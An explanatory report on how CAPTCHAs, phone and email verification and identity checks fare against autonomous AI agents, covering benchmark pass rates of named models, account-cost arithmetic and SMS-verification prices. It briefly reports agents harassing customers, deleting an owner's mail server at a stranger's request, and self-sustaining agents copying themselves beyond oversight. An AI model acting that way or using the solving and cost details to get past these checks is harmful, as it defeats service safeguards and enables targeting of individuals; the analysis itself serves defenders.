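# Whether identity verification, account creation and payment controls hold against autonomous AI agents

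## What account and payment controls check, and what it means for them to hold

Account and payment controls are the checks that online services run before they let someone open an account, log in or move money. Most people have seen some of them, such as the picture grid with traffic lights to click, the six-digit code sent by text message or the bank's request for a passport photo. Others are hidden, such as the software that scores card payments for signs of fraud. Services need these checks because an internet connection doesn't prove who is using it. In 1997, the search engine AltaVista introduced the first web test for telling people from software, according to *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* in Communications of the ACM. It asked visitors to type the blurred, squiggly letters they saw. A few years later, a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University named this kind of test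 CAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA comes before a web action and is meant to be easy for people and hard for software. The aim was to keep automated programs from collecting free email accounts, posting spam and buying up concert tickets.

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes many steps on its own, such as browsing, filling in forms and paying. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, if there is one. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports that more than 65% of the customers of Arkose Labs, a company that sells verification systems, encountered agents in transactions such as logins, registrations and checkouts between July and September 2026. Of the agent sessions that Arkose judged legitimate, 97.7% included no verified statement of identity. Arkose's customers are not a random sample of the web, so these percentages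 may not apply to other sites.

Whether the checks hold against agents has no single answer, because they do different jobs and "hold" can mean several things.

### Five questions about whoever is connecting

| What the service wants to know | Typical control | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a person? | CAPTCHA; liveness check (a test that the face before a camera belongs to someone present) | Who the person is, and how many accounts they have |
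| Is this a new person? | Phone code, with a limit on accounts per number | Whether one person controls several numbers |
| Which person is it? | Identity documents and a face comparison | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Was this action authorised? | Password; confirmation of a payment | Whether the user understood what they approved |
| Does this behaviour look harmful? | Fraud scoring | Who is behind it |

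Researchers distinguish between the top three rows, although a passport check seems to settle them all. *SoK: The Ghost Trilemma* (2023) treats being human, being unique and being in a given place as separate things to verify. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a person without giving a name. An issuer would grant each person at most one, and the holder would appear to each service under a different pseudonym. A forum could then keep a banned user from signing up again without learning who the user was.

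A phone code is a rough check that an account belongs to a new person. It shows only that somebody can read messages sent to a number, and treating that somebody as a new person assumes that numbers are scarce. Services differ in how many accounts they allow per number. When researchers opened test accounts for *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023), Google accepted two accounts per number and Amazon accepted one.

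Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which the law requires of banks and many payment firms, are meant to establish who a customer is. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's rules for proving identity online, divides the work into resolution (the details point to one person), validation (the documents are genuine and accurate) and verification (the applicant is the documents' owner). A forged licence should fail at validation, and a genuine but stolen one at verification. The guidelines apply only to natural persons, so an agent cannot go through the process in its own right.

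Authorisation is separate from identity because a fully identified customer's account can still send a payment the customer never agreed to. Whether the customer agreed is harder to establish when a delegate acts for them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for records of which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Payment systems built for agents are meant to provide some of this information.

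Fraud scoring is based on conduct. Temoshok and colleagues list typical signals, including the age of a phone or email account, the hardware and software traits of the device, and the frequency of transactions. A high score may trigger a step-up check, an extra verification that ordinary sessions don't require. Scoring will sometimes flag honest customers, which limits how strict a service can be. Kevin Gosschalk, who runs Arkose Labs, argues in the Communications of the ACM article that services should stop trying to establish who is human and concentrate on bad behaviour. Gosschalk has a product to sell, but a case that Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* supports the distinction. At one marketplace, 414,210 visits that tried out stolen passwords passed as AI agent traffic, while a real agent passed as an ordinary desktop browser. The marketplace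 could not have decided which visitors to turn away just by knowing which were software.

### Five grades of holding

A control can hold by preventing an action, making it expensive, delaying it, recording it, or allowing quick removal afterwards. These run from the strongest protection to the weakest, though a control can do well on one and badly on the next.

Prevention means that an attempt fails no matter how often someone repeats it. The top level in the US guidelines comes closest, because it requires a trained employee to deal with the applicant at a physical site and collect a biometric, such as a fingerprint. An agent can't provide a fingerprint itself, but it may be able to find a person to provide one.

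Many controls only add expense, and sometimes very little. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) reports that human CAPTCHA solving costs $1 to $4 per thousand, well under a cent each. Phone codes cost more. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) cites average prices of $0.26 for a US verification and $0.10 for a British one in the year to July 2025.

Minimum account ages and the days a payment takes to settle both cause delay. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reprints a message from a self-described AI agent that ran into both. By its own account, these delays, CAPTCHAs and its network address's poor reputation stopped it during twenty hours of trying, before any service asked for identification. The agent had a 24-hour deadline, so a two-day wait was enough to stop it, but a patient attacker would wait.

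A trail matters for attribution, which means tracing an action back to an identifiable person or organisation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) defines "identity binding" as authenticating an identity and tying it to an agent or its actions, which can be done without revealing the identity to everyone. Today the evidence is usually split between parties. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that the victim sees the harmful act but not the account behind the agent, while the company hosting the AI model has the account and its logs but no efficient way to find the relevant session. Investigators can connect the two using platform records and legal process, but Chocron and colleagues think this works only for individual incidents and fails when there are thousands.

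Quick removal is the weakest grade, but it is still useful. In the 2023 tests, Facebook let the researchers create several accounts in rapid succession, then immediately blocked the extra ones. An account that lasts an hour may be worthless to a spammer, but it can be enough for someone who wants to publish one thing about one person.

### Three cases that look alike at the sign-up page

An agent might fill out the same registration form in any of three situations, and the service may be unable to tell at the time which situation applies.

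In the simplest case, a person uses an agent as a tool. That person wants the outcome, starts the agent and does not want to get caught. They can be traced, and the fear of being traced can deter them.

A verified user's agent may also exceed its instructions. Identity checks correctly pass in this case because the customer is real, unique and known. Chocron and colleagues describe an agent told to reduce cancellations, which discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. In a case study from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at somebody else's request. Only controls on authorisation or behaviour could catch such actions as they happen. Tracing the agent afterwards may be simple, but tracing the person behind it can fail inside an organisation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases where investigators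 can identify the agent but not whom it was working for, because several people shared credentials or nobody logged who had ordered which task.

Some agents may have no principal behind them. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define the full version as a persistent system that acquires the resources to keep itself running and acts without continuing human participation. It would earn its own money, buy its own computing power and copy itself between hosts. In April 2026 they found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long, though one of their reasons, a 2.5% success rate on freelance projects, comes from a 2025 benchmark and is a poor guide to current models. An agent could also end up without a principal even if it can't earn money. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses the "orphan" AI whose guardian has disappeared, and an agent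 with a prepaid account could keep running after its owner has lost interest in it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that agents are not legal entities, so even a perfect audit trail might end at something nobody can sue or prosecute. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes preventing this by refusing to register an agent that acts for itself and letting a detached agent's credentials expire, which works only where services insist on registration.

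### What an account costs

A little arithmetic shows why it matters whom a control is supposed to stop. Suppose a service places three checks in front of a new account, and one attempt at them costs C. The attempt passes the checks with probabilities p1, p2 and p3. If the checks are independent, it passes all three with probability p1 × p2 × p3, and the average number of attempts per success is one divided by that product. So:

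cost of a working account = C / (p1 × p2 × p3)

As a hypothetical example, if each attempt costs $0.50 and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, their product is 0.09. An account then takes about eleven attempts and costs $5.56 on average.

At that price, 10,000 accounts cost about $55,600. Bulk abuse needs accounts on this scale. For example, if every account has one vote, taking a quarter of the votes in a community with 3,000 honest members requires 1,000 false accounts. Targeting one person may need only a few accounts, and three cost about $17. Even an unlucky attacker is likely to spend little, since 25 attempts cost $12.50 and give a 90% chance of at least one account. If the service makes each attempt ten times as expensive, the bulk operator's bill rises to about $556,000, which could well end the business, while three accounts for targeting one person still cost only about $167.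 A control that makes bulk abuse too expensive may therefore do very little to protect an individual whom somebody has singled out.

The formula assumes that the checks are independent and that every attempt incurs the full cost, but either assumption may be wrong. If any attempt good enough to pass the hardest check also passes the other two, the chance of success is 0.2 and an account costs $2.50. If the qualities that help an attempt pass one check hurt it at another, the price is higher than the formula gives. Repeated attempts may not be independent either. A pass rate of 0.2 could mean that every agent succeeds one time in five, or that one agent in five always succeeds and the rest waste money by retrying. Attempts that fail early also cost less. If the $0.50 is split into 5, 15 and 30 cents for the three stages, and each amount is paid only when an attempt reaches that stage, the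 price falls to $3.56. Account removal raises the price. If half of the new accounts are removed before they are of any use, $5.56 becomes $11.11.

Researchers have studied the assumption about sharing most carefully. Suppose a phone number costs K and can serve up to m accounts, each of which costs a further c. Then g accounts cost g(K + c) if each has its own number, but only K⌈g/m⌉ + gc if they share (with g/m rounded up to a whole number). Using prices from 2013–2014 and five accounts per number, Maleki and colleagues calculate that pricing each account separately gives estimates 1.6 to 4.3 times too high. Raising the price of a single code could even backfire, because honest users would pay more while the bulk buyer used something else. A low enough cap on accounts per number removes the discount. Sharing makes no difference to someone who needs one account, because the two formulas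 are identical when g = 1.

So the corrections mostly change the price by a factor of two to four, which is small compared with the more than 3,000-fold difference between three accounts and 10,000. The exception is a check that an attempt has practically no chance of passing. An attacker can't get past such a check by spending more, and it works equally well whether it protects one person or a million.

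### Why single targets have been safer than the arithmetic suggests

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) explains why criminals who want money don't already target more people this way, even though a few accounts are so cheap. Their expected gain must exceed all their costs, including the cost of finding a suitable victim and turning access into cash. Scalable attacks, such as mass phishing, cost little more when the number of targets doubles. The cost of attacks that take work on each victim rises with the number of victims, so the attacker has to choose well. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in twenty, the outward signs of a good victim must be 500 times as common among good victims as among everyone else. Such signs are hard to find. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, concluded that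 targeted attackers must look for people of far more than average value.

Somebody with a grudge escapes most of these constraints because they have already picked the victim and do not need to make a profit. Herley expressly left non-financial attacks out of the analysis. Such an attacker still has to research the person, write the messages and keep a false persona consistent for weeks. Adler and colleagues observe that dependence on human labour has limited both the quality and the scale of online deception. A capable agent reduces that labour. It may leave the price of accounts unchanged, but that offers little reassurance, because price was probably never the main obstacle to targeting an individual.

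The lowest level of identity proofing in the US guidelines aims to limit "highly scalable attacks", such as automated enrolment, and the next level up is the first to address targeted attacks. Checks on transaction frequency are also better suited to catching large-scale attacks, since opening three accounts over a fortnight wouldn't look unusual. A control helps a single victim only if it prevents the act, leaves a usable trail, or gets the material taken down fast.

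Targeting an individual generally takes information about them, a way to contact them, perhaps a place to publish, and usually some money. Sometimes it also takes a hired person. Controls cover these needs unevenly. Much of the information is open to anyone without an account. Contact and publishing mostly depend on email, phone and social media accounts, where the main checks are CAPTCHAs and phone codes. Identity documents are requested chiefly by banks and payment firms. Hiring someone may involve an account, a payment and another person, who can ask what the job is for and refuse it.

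## CAPTCHAs and the agents that solve them

A CAPTCHA is often the first control an agent meets when it tries to open an account. The familiar puzzle is only one part of a CAPTCHA, and many visitors never see it.

### From page load to verdict

When a page with a CAPTCHA loads, the browser runs code from the CAPTCHA provider, which is often a different company from the one running the website. The code records the visitor's behavior, including mouse movements and typing patterns, and the provider uses this data to calculate a risk score. Visitors with a good score may only have to tick a box or do nothing, while those with a poor score get a puzzle.

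*COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a website checks a CAPTCHA answer. The browser shows one or more images and an instruction, while the correct answer stays on the server. After the visitor submits an answer, the browser receives a token, a string of characters that works like a receipt. The browser sends the token to the website, whose server checks it with the CAPTCHA provider and then accepts or rejects the request. The check shows whether the visitor passed, but not who or what solved the puzzle.

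A visitor who solves the puzzle can therefore still be rejected for looking suspicious, and one who answers wrongly can get another puzzle. Most benchmarks measure only whether an agent solves the puzzle, so their scores can overestimate or underestimate how often it would get through on a live site.

### From distorted text to logic puzzles

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the history as an arms race. Distorted text worked until neural networks learned to read it, and providers then moved to grids of photographs, which software also learned to solve. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) cites an early attack that used image-recognition software to pass 70.78% of the image challenges in Google's reCAPTCHA. In 2024, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer at ETH Zurich came close to solving every image-classification puzzle in reCAPTCHA v2, the version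 with the tick box and the photo grid. Their detector, trained on 14,000 images, could recognize only the 13 categories in its training data, and it did significantly worse when it wasn't disguised as an ordinary visitor. Many websites still use v2, partly because it is easy to install.

Providers also introduced puzzles that need some reasoning, such as rotating an object or matching icons. A multimodal model, which takes in both text and images, can attempt an unfamiliar instruction that a specialised detector can't follow. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) tested agents on 20 types of these puzzles. It left out distorted text and simple image classification because ordinary classifiers could already solve them. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%, and people solved 93.3%. Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25% each. Each agent attempted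 each puzzle type once, so 40% probably means eight puzzles out of 20. A few lucky clicks could have changed the agents' ranking, but luck can't explain the 53-point gap between the best agent and people.

The gap soon closed on some puzzles. By February 2026, Liu and colleagues had found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro picked out the right animal every time. On "Bingo", where the solver swaps two tiles to complete a line, leading models succeeded 80–90% of the time. Liu and colleagues think these puzzles are easy for agents because each one breaks down into short steps that an agent can check on the screen as it goes.

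### Eight models in a browser

In June 2026, Song, Su and colleagues published a more demanding test in *HLL* (2026), short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification". They ran eight models on ten families of puzzle, which included copying distorted text, clicking icons in order, sliding a piece into a gap and swapping misplaced tiles to restore a picture. The agents looked at the page, acted, looked at the result, and continued until they submitted an answer, ran out of steps or reached the limit of twenty minutes per puzzle. A live CAPTCHA may allow much less time. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) relays an account of an Anthropic model that second-guessed itself for so long that its puzzle expired.

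| Model | Clean page, ten families (%) | Cluttered page, ten families (%) | Right answer, eight families (%) | Right answer and valid process, same eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 65.8 | 26.3 |
| Grok-4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 51.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 5.0 |
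| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 11.9 | 2.5 |
| GLM-5V | 16.2 | 16.2 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

The averages hide large differences between puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 96% on eight of the ten families, but only 63.0% on rearranging a board and 55.5% on clicking icons in order. A website usually shows visitors one or two kinds of puzzle, so which kinds it chooses matters more than the average score.

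Clutter, meaning unrelated page content around the puzzle and sometimes decoy buttons, lowered the scores of most of the stronger models by 8 to 11 points but made no real difference to GPT-5.4. Scores fell further on harder versions of the puzzles, which Song and colleagues made for five puzzle families by shrinking the margin for error or adding similar-looking choices. On those five, Claude Opus 4.6's average fell from 97.8% to 62.0%, GPT-5.4's from 79.2% to 37.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 73.7% to 24.0%.

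In a further test, Song and colleagues also checked how the agent had reached its answer. They call this dynamic validation, and define success as:

S(x, τ) = S_static(x, τ) × V_f(τ)

Here x is the puzzle and τ is the record of one attempt. S_static is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. V_f is 1 if the attempt satisfies the process rules for that family of puzzle, or if the process checks are off, and 0 otherwise. The two are multiplied, so a right answer scores 0 when V_f is 0. The rules cover, for example, whether the agent actually dragged the piece across the screen, whether each move on a board was legal, and whether the agent kept repeating the same mistake.

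Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8% with process checks on, so only about a quarter of its right answers would have passed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly two thirds of its right answers and took first place. Song and colleagues did not try to reproduce commercial bot detection in full, so these scores do not predict results on live websites. The scores are also noisy. Under the scoring formula, process checks can only turn successes into failures, yet GPT-5.4's score on restoring tiles rose from 36.5% to 50.3% when the checks were on. The two figures presumably come from separate runs, and differences of ten points on a single CAPTCHA family may mean little, but the falls at the top of the table are much larger.

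### Which puzzles still resist

In December 2025, Wang and colleagues studied which puzzle designs models can solve and how much each solution costs. They gave seven models 378 puzzles of 18 types as pictures with instructions, without a browser. The models got 42.3% right on the first try, and better-written prompts raised this only to 43.4%. Wang and colleagues called a type "broken" if the models' average success rate on it was above 40%. Eleven types met that standard, including Bingo, picking out animals, matching images and tracing a path. For GPT-5, each successful solution to a broken type cost less than ten cents on average.

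Success rates on six types stayed below 20%, and each success on them cost ten to a hundred times as much. The models often understood the task but failed to carry it out. GPT-5 correctly described how to follow a car's route to its end, then clicked more than 700 pixels away from the right spot. It also added up the dice in a picture and got 92 instead of 69, probably because it had counted some of the side faces. Wang and colleagues concluded that puzzles are hard for the models when they require a precise location, a count of small objects in a cluttered scene, or several such things at once.

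Some of that advice has held up better than the rest. Zhang, Fan and colleagues built new puzzles of the same types and published their results in *CaptchaArena* (September 2026).

| Puzzle | GPT-5, Wang and colleagues (%) | Best model, Zhang and colleagues (%) | People, Zhang and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn an object to match a reference | 0 | 94.5 | 100 |
| Click icons in order | 10 | 93.2 | 97.5 |
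| Place a dot at the end of a path | 15 | 88.5 | 100 |
| Click the largest area | 20 | 60.6 | 97.5 |
| Add up the dice | 0 | 22.5 | 83.0 |
| Select every square containing an object | 30 | 12.5 | 73.5 |

The two studies used different puzzles, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, precise clicking no longer looks like a dependable barrier, while counting dice and selecting squares still do. On three of the rows, the best model was a small open one that Zhang and colleagues had trained on puzzles from the same source. Training raised its overall first-try score from 11.4% to 70.5%. After further training, it scored 71.7% on Zhang and colleagues' own puzzles but only 20.0% on a collection derived from CAPTCHAs on real websites. An attacker who trains a model this way probably needs examples similar to the target site's puzzles.

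Zhang and colleagues did not test the latest commercial models. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested them in November 2026 in *TuringSpace*, after observing that models had largely solved existing CAPTCHA benchmarks. Their 125 tasks require spatial understanding, such as moving a sofa around a corner in a corridor. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%, compared with 94.1% for people. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3, solved 32.0%. A well-designed puzzle can therefore still separate people from the strongest models, but the best model's pass rate of about three quarters is already high for a security control. Training helped here too, raising a small model's score from 1.6% to 33.1%.

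Some redesigns do much better at first. Wang and colleagues changed the animal puzzle to require clicking on every visible eye, and GPT-5's pass rate fell from over 95% to zero. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 still passed 23.3% of the time, and an attacker can choose whichever model does best. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues presented 27 new puzzle families on which leading agents had single-digit pass rates. Ding and colleagues object that several of these depend on animation or timed clicks, which an agent working from still screenshots can't perceive. An agent with a video feed might therefore find them much easier.

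A successful redesign may also work only briefly. In a simulation by Salman and Bicakci, a CAPTCHA operator changed its images every month for a year to defeat one part of their solver. The solver recovered every time without anyone labelling the new images.

### Retries, and why 50% means different things

Solving a given CAPTCHA half the time would be a poor result for an agent working as an assistant. If a user's errand involves three websites with a CAPTCHA on each, and the agent gets one try at each, it will finish only one errand in eight.

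An attacker usually needs one success and doesn't mind the failures before it. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At a 50% pass rate per try, an attacker has an 87.5% chance of getting through within three independent tries and a 96.9% chance within five. Because the attacker stops after succeeding, an attacker allowed three tries makes only 1.75 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes even the redesigned animal puzzle on 23.3% of tries, so it would get through within three tries 55% of the time. This is why Liu and colleagues treat a 50% pass rate as a critical failure and say that defenders must push the rate close to zero.

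Ding and colleagues' results show both sides of this. They gave each model three versions of every task. GPT-6 Astra solved all three versions of only 58.4% of the tasks, which would frustrate anyone relying on it. But its overall success rate was 74.1%, so it must have solved one or more versions of at least 82% of the tasks.

The formula assumes that tries are independent, so it can overstate how much retries help. Zhang and colleagues' trained model solved 70.5% of puzzles in one try and 86.0% within five, whereas the formula would predict over 99%. The shortfall comes mostly from puzzles that the model can hardly do. On a sliding puzzle, where the model tended to understand the task but make mistakes carrying it out, its success rate rose from 42.2% in one try to 91.0% within five. On selecting squares, it rose only from 9.6% to 27.5%. Learning from failures seems to add little. When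 Wang and colleagues let GPT-5 remember its earlier attempts at nine hard puzzle types, it succeeded within three tries 24.4% of the time, compared with a predicted 21.0%.

*Robot Visions* (2026) reports 43.5% accuracy per puzzle for the weakest model tested. By the formula, that gives about a 94% chance of success within five tries. The measured success rate in live reCAPTCHA sessions, with Google's actual retry rules and risk scoring, was 92.6%. At least for that system, the retry rules and risk scoring did not stop most attempts.

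A website can respond by allowing fewer tries. With a single try, the attacker in the example would still succeed 50% of the time, which is too often to protect anything valuable. Strict limits also turn away honest visitors. In Zhang and colleagues' test, people failed to select the right squares 26.5% of the time. Three tries would let about 98% of them through if their errors were independent, but would raise the best model's chances from 12.5% to 33%. A limit also works only if the website can tell which attempts come from the same visitor, which is difficult before the visitor has an account.

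### Whether CAPTCHAs still raise the cost

A CAPTCHA can be useful even if software can solve it. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original premise as economic: a task that is easy for a person but expensive for software raises the cost of registering accounts at machine speed. Someone running a solver that passes 90% of the time still has to pay for the computing power, and the solver takes longer than a script on an unprotected page.

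The charge for solving a CAPTCHA is now small. Salman and Bicakci list a general-purpose solver based on GPT-4o that cost $2.40 per hundred solutions, or $240 for 10,000, and typically took about 22 seconds per puzzle. Their own solver runs an open model on the user's hardware, so it has no fee per puzzle. These figures exclude the cost of getting a good risk score, which may well be the larger expense for somebody who wants thousands of accounts.

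A CAPTCHA can add only a few cents to the price of an account, even if it is very hard for machines, because an attacker can pay people to solve it. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human solution costs at most two cents. If a new design makes a machine solution cost $5, the attacker can buy a human one instead, and the website can't make the puzzle too hard for people without losing customers.

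A CAPTCHA still keeps out simple scripts that don't use a model, and the few cents it adds to the cost of each account can matter to a spammer with very thin margins. But a CAPTCHA does almost nothing to protect a person from someone who wants to harass them from two or three accounts.

### The burden on people and honest agents

Making puzzles harder for models tends to make them harder for people. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests a CAPTCHA prototype that asks visitors to find objects hidden in pictures. On one family of pictures, people scored 68.6% and models 47.4%, so the puzzle favoured people but would still have stopped nearly a third of them. On another, the best model outscored people, 88.2% to 71.4%. Other families favoured people more strongly than the first did.

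Disabled people are likely to do worse than these averages. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, CAPTCHAs cause particular problems for people with sensory or cognitive impairments, and many systems make no allowance for slow responses or neurodivergent behaviour. Replacing the puzzle with a silent score doesn't solve this, because the score depends on the person behaving like a typical user. People who protect their privacy have a similar problem. Mauro Migliardi, a computer scientist at Padua University, points out in the same article that someone who clears all their browsing data looks like a machine.

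Agents working for honest users also get stuck on CAPTCHAs. Luo and colleagues call them a major roadblock for agents on shopping and login pages, and Zhang and colleagues note that one failed puzzle can stop a whole task. Builders of earlier agent benchmarks often dropped websites with CAPTCHAs, so scores on those benchmarks may overstate how useful agents are in practice. CAPTCHAs don't test what a visitor intends to do, so an agent booking a train for a blind person may get the same puzzle as one registering accounts for spam, and the spammer can more easily absorb a failure and try again.

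## Email and phone verification

After the CAPTCHA, a service usually asks a new visitor for an email address or phone number, then sends a link to click or a short code to type in. A correct response shows only that the visitor could read messages sent there at that moment. The number may belong to someone else, and the visitor may lose access to it years before the account closes.

According to Trend Micro's *Can You Rely on OTPs?*, platforms assume that text-message checks limit each person to one account and one phone. That assumption fails when people can borrow numbers. *Your Code is 0000* (2023), a study of disposable phone numbers, found that people mostly used them to avoid giving a personal number when a service asked for one. Nearly 80% of the messages in its data contained a one-time code, and the senders included Google, Facebook, banks and governments. The study concluded that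 online services had no effective protection against disposable numbers, although some may have improved since.

### From a mailbox to a mobile contract

Email verification depends on checks by other companies. A forum asks for an email address, and the email provider may ask for a phone number before it opens a mailbox. The number comes from a mobile carrier, which charges for it and may require a contract or a passport. A forum that accepts any email address therefore gets only as much protection as the least demanding email provider offers.

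Email addresses are plentiful because another mailbox costs a provider almost nothing, and anyone who owns a domain name can create as many addresses under it as they like. Phone numbers are scarcer because carriers control the supply and a SIM card, the chip that ties a phone to a number, costs money. In their cost model, Maleki and colleagues used 2013–2014 prices of half a cent for an email account and 14 cents for a phone code.

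Phone numbers are harder to get in some countries than in others. In the US and the UK, a customer can buy a prepaid SIM card without showing identification, whereas Japan and Australia require it. Registration rules should make numbers harder to collect in bulk. They also give investigators a name to start from, though that person may have resold the card.

### What a verification costs

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index is the best measure of prices in the market for text-message verifications, in which a vendor supplies a phone number and passes on the code that arrives. It tracks daily prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, uses the index to study this market. The index's builders identified seventeen vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on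 the top ten. Four of these supply the prices at any one time, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, or five, according to the index's own *Methodology*. The averages give more weight to offers with more verifications in stock.

Over the year to July 2025, a phone verification cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese number, about 60 times the $0.08 it cost with a Russian one. The average was $3.24 with an Australian number, $0.26 with an American one and $0.10 with a British one. blue News' *What does a bot army cost?* (2025) also lists $2.54 for Turkey and $2.18 for Malta. By platform, the average was $1.02 for WhatsApp, $0.89 for Telegram, and $0.08 to $0.12 for Facebook, X, Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn and Amazon.

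The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. That is plausible, but ID rules alone can't explain the high prices, because Russia also requires identification for a SIM card and had the lowest price of the seven countries.

These prices cover a single verification. Other sellers offer ready-made accounts. A verification can also fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one big provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. The University of Cambridge attributes much of the gap to the type of number. Many platforms now recognise and refuse the virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk, but SIM cards from ordinary carriers are much harder to distinguish from those of normal customers.

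The researchers also looked at eight platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. Average prices rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, and showed no link to elections on the other six. Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so someone who wants to pass as a local voter needs a local number, whereas a Facebook account can come from anywhere. The pattern fits a surge in demand from influence campaigns, though prices alone can't show who was buying. The increases may be useful as a warning sign, but at roughly 11 cents on Telegram and 15 cents on WhatsApp, they would hardly discourage a campaign.

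### One account and ten thousand

The table shows the average price in each country divided by the two success rates from the Facebook test, so the figures include the cost of failed attempts. They are rough because the researchers measured those rates only for American accounts on one platform. They also cover only the cost of the phone check.

| Country of the number | One account, 90% success | One account, 21% success | 10,000 accounts, 90% success | 10,000 accounts, 21% success |
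|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.09 | $0.38 | $900 | $3,800 |
| UK | $0.11 | $0.48 | $1,100 | $4,800 |
| US | $0.29 | $1.24 | $2,900 | $12,400 |
| Australia | $3.60 | $15.43 | $36,000 | $154,300 |
| Japan | $5.48 | $23.48 | $54,800 | $234,800 |

The choice of country matters to a bulk operator. Ten thousand accounts with British numbers cost about as much as a laptop, while ten thousand with Japanese numbers could cost more than a year's salary. But the operator can usually choose a cheap country, unless the platform displays the phone number or requires a local one. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the Science paper, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial", which is true of a single account even with a Japanese number.

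The bulk figures may still be too high, because one number can verify several accounts. Maleki and colleagues reran their model with the Cambridge prices for American and British codes, keeping the older prices for SIM cards. In that run, pricing every account separately overstated the bulk buyer's cost by a factor of 1.18 to 4.32. To remove the discount, a service would have to allow only one account per number in the US, and one to four in the UK, depending on what a SIM card costs. Google says it has a limit but does not publish it.

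Such a limit also applies to only one service. Anton Dek, the paper's lead author, says that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the cost of the card from the most popular apps and then profit from all the others, so a verification can sell for less than the card. Each platform might have only one account registered to the number, which would not look unusual.

### Raids and bans

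Much of the supply comes from SIM farms, banks of devices that each hold many SIM cards. In October 2025, police from Latvia, Austria and Estonia, working with Europol, broke up a network that supplied phone numbers to people in more than 80 countries. They seized 1,200 devices and 40,000 active SIM cards and arrested seven people, CyberScoop reported. Europol, quoted in Finance Magnates' *Cybercrime-as-a-Service Network Taken Down in Europe*, said customers had created more than 49 million online accounts through the network. That is over 1,200 accounts for every active card seized, so the operators must have used each card many times, replaced their cards often, or both.

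A month earlier, the U.S. Secret Service (2025) had announced that it had found more than 300 SIM servers and 100,000 SIM cards around New York. The agency did not mention account creation. It said that someone had used the network to threaten senior US officials anonymously, which makes this the clearest case of such equipment being used to target particular people. In *US Secret Service Finds 300 Simboxes in New York*, Commsrisk credits the agency with uncovering a significant criminal operation but urges scepticism about its broader claims, especially the danger to the country's telephone network.

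The UK has gone further and banned SIM farms. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Jackson's *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (2026) reports that the ban had taken effect by early November, and describes a SIM farm as a device that can use five or more SIM cards simultaneously or interchangeably. Some businesses have good reasons to own one, and the official guidance, the Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026), covers legitimate uses as well as the offences. In a related investigation, the carrier VodafoneThree identified suspected farms and passed the information to police, who made eight arrests and recovered more than a million stolen card details. A National Crime Agency official quoted in Baldock's *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (2026)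 said that SIM farms let criminals create "huge numbers of fake online accounts".

It is still unclear whether the raids or the British ban have raised prices. The averages in the Science paper stop in July 2025, before the raids and well before the ban. The ten-cent British price therefore dates from when SIM farms were still legal there, although the University of Cambridge's announcement dates the law to April 2025, a year too early. The researchers suggest using the index to track the ban's effect.

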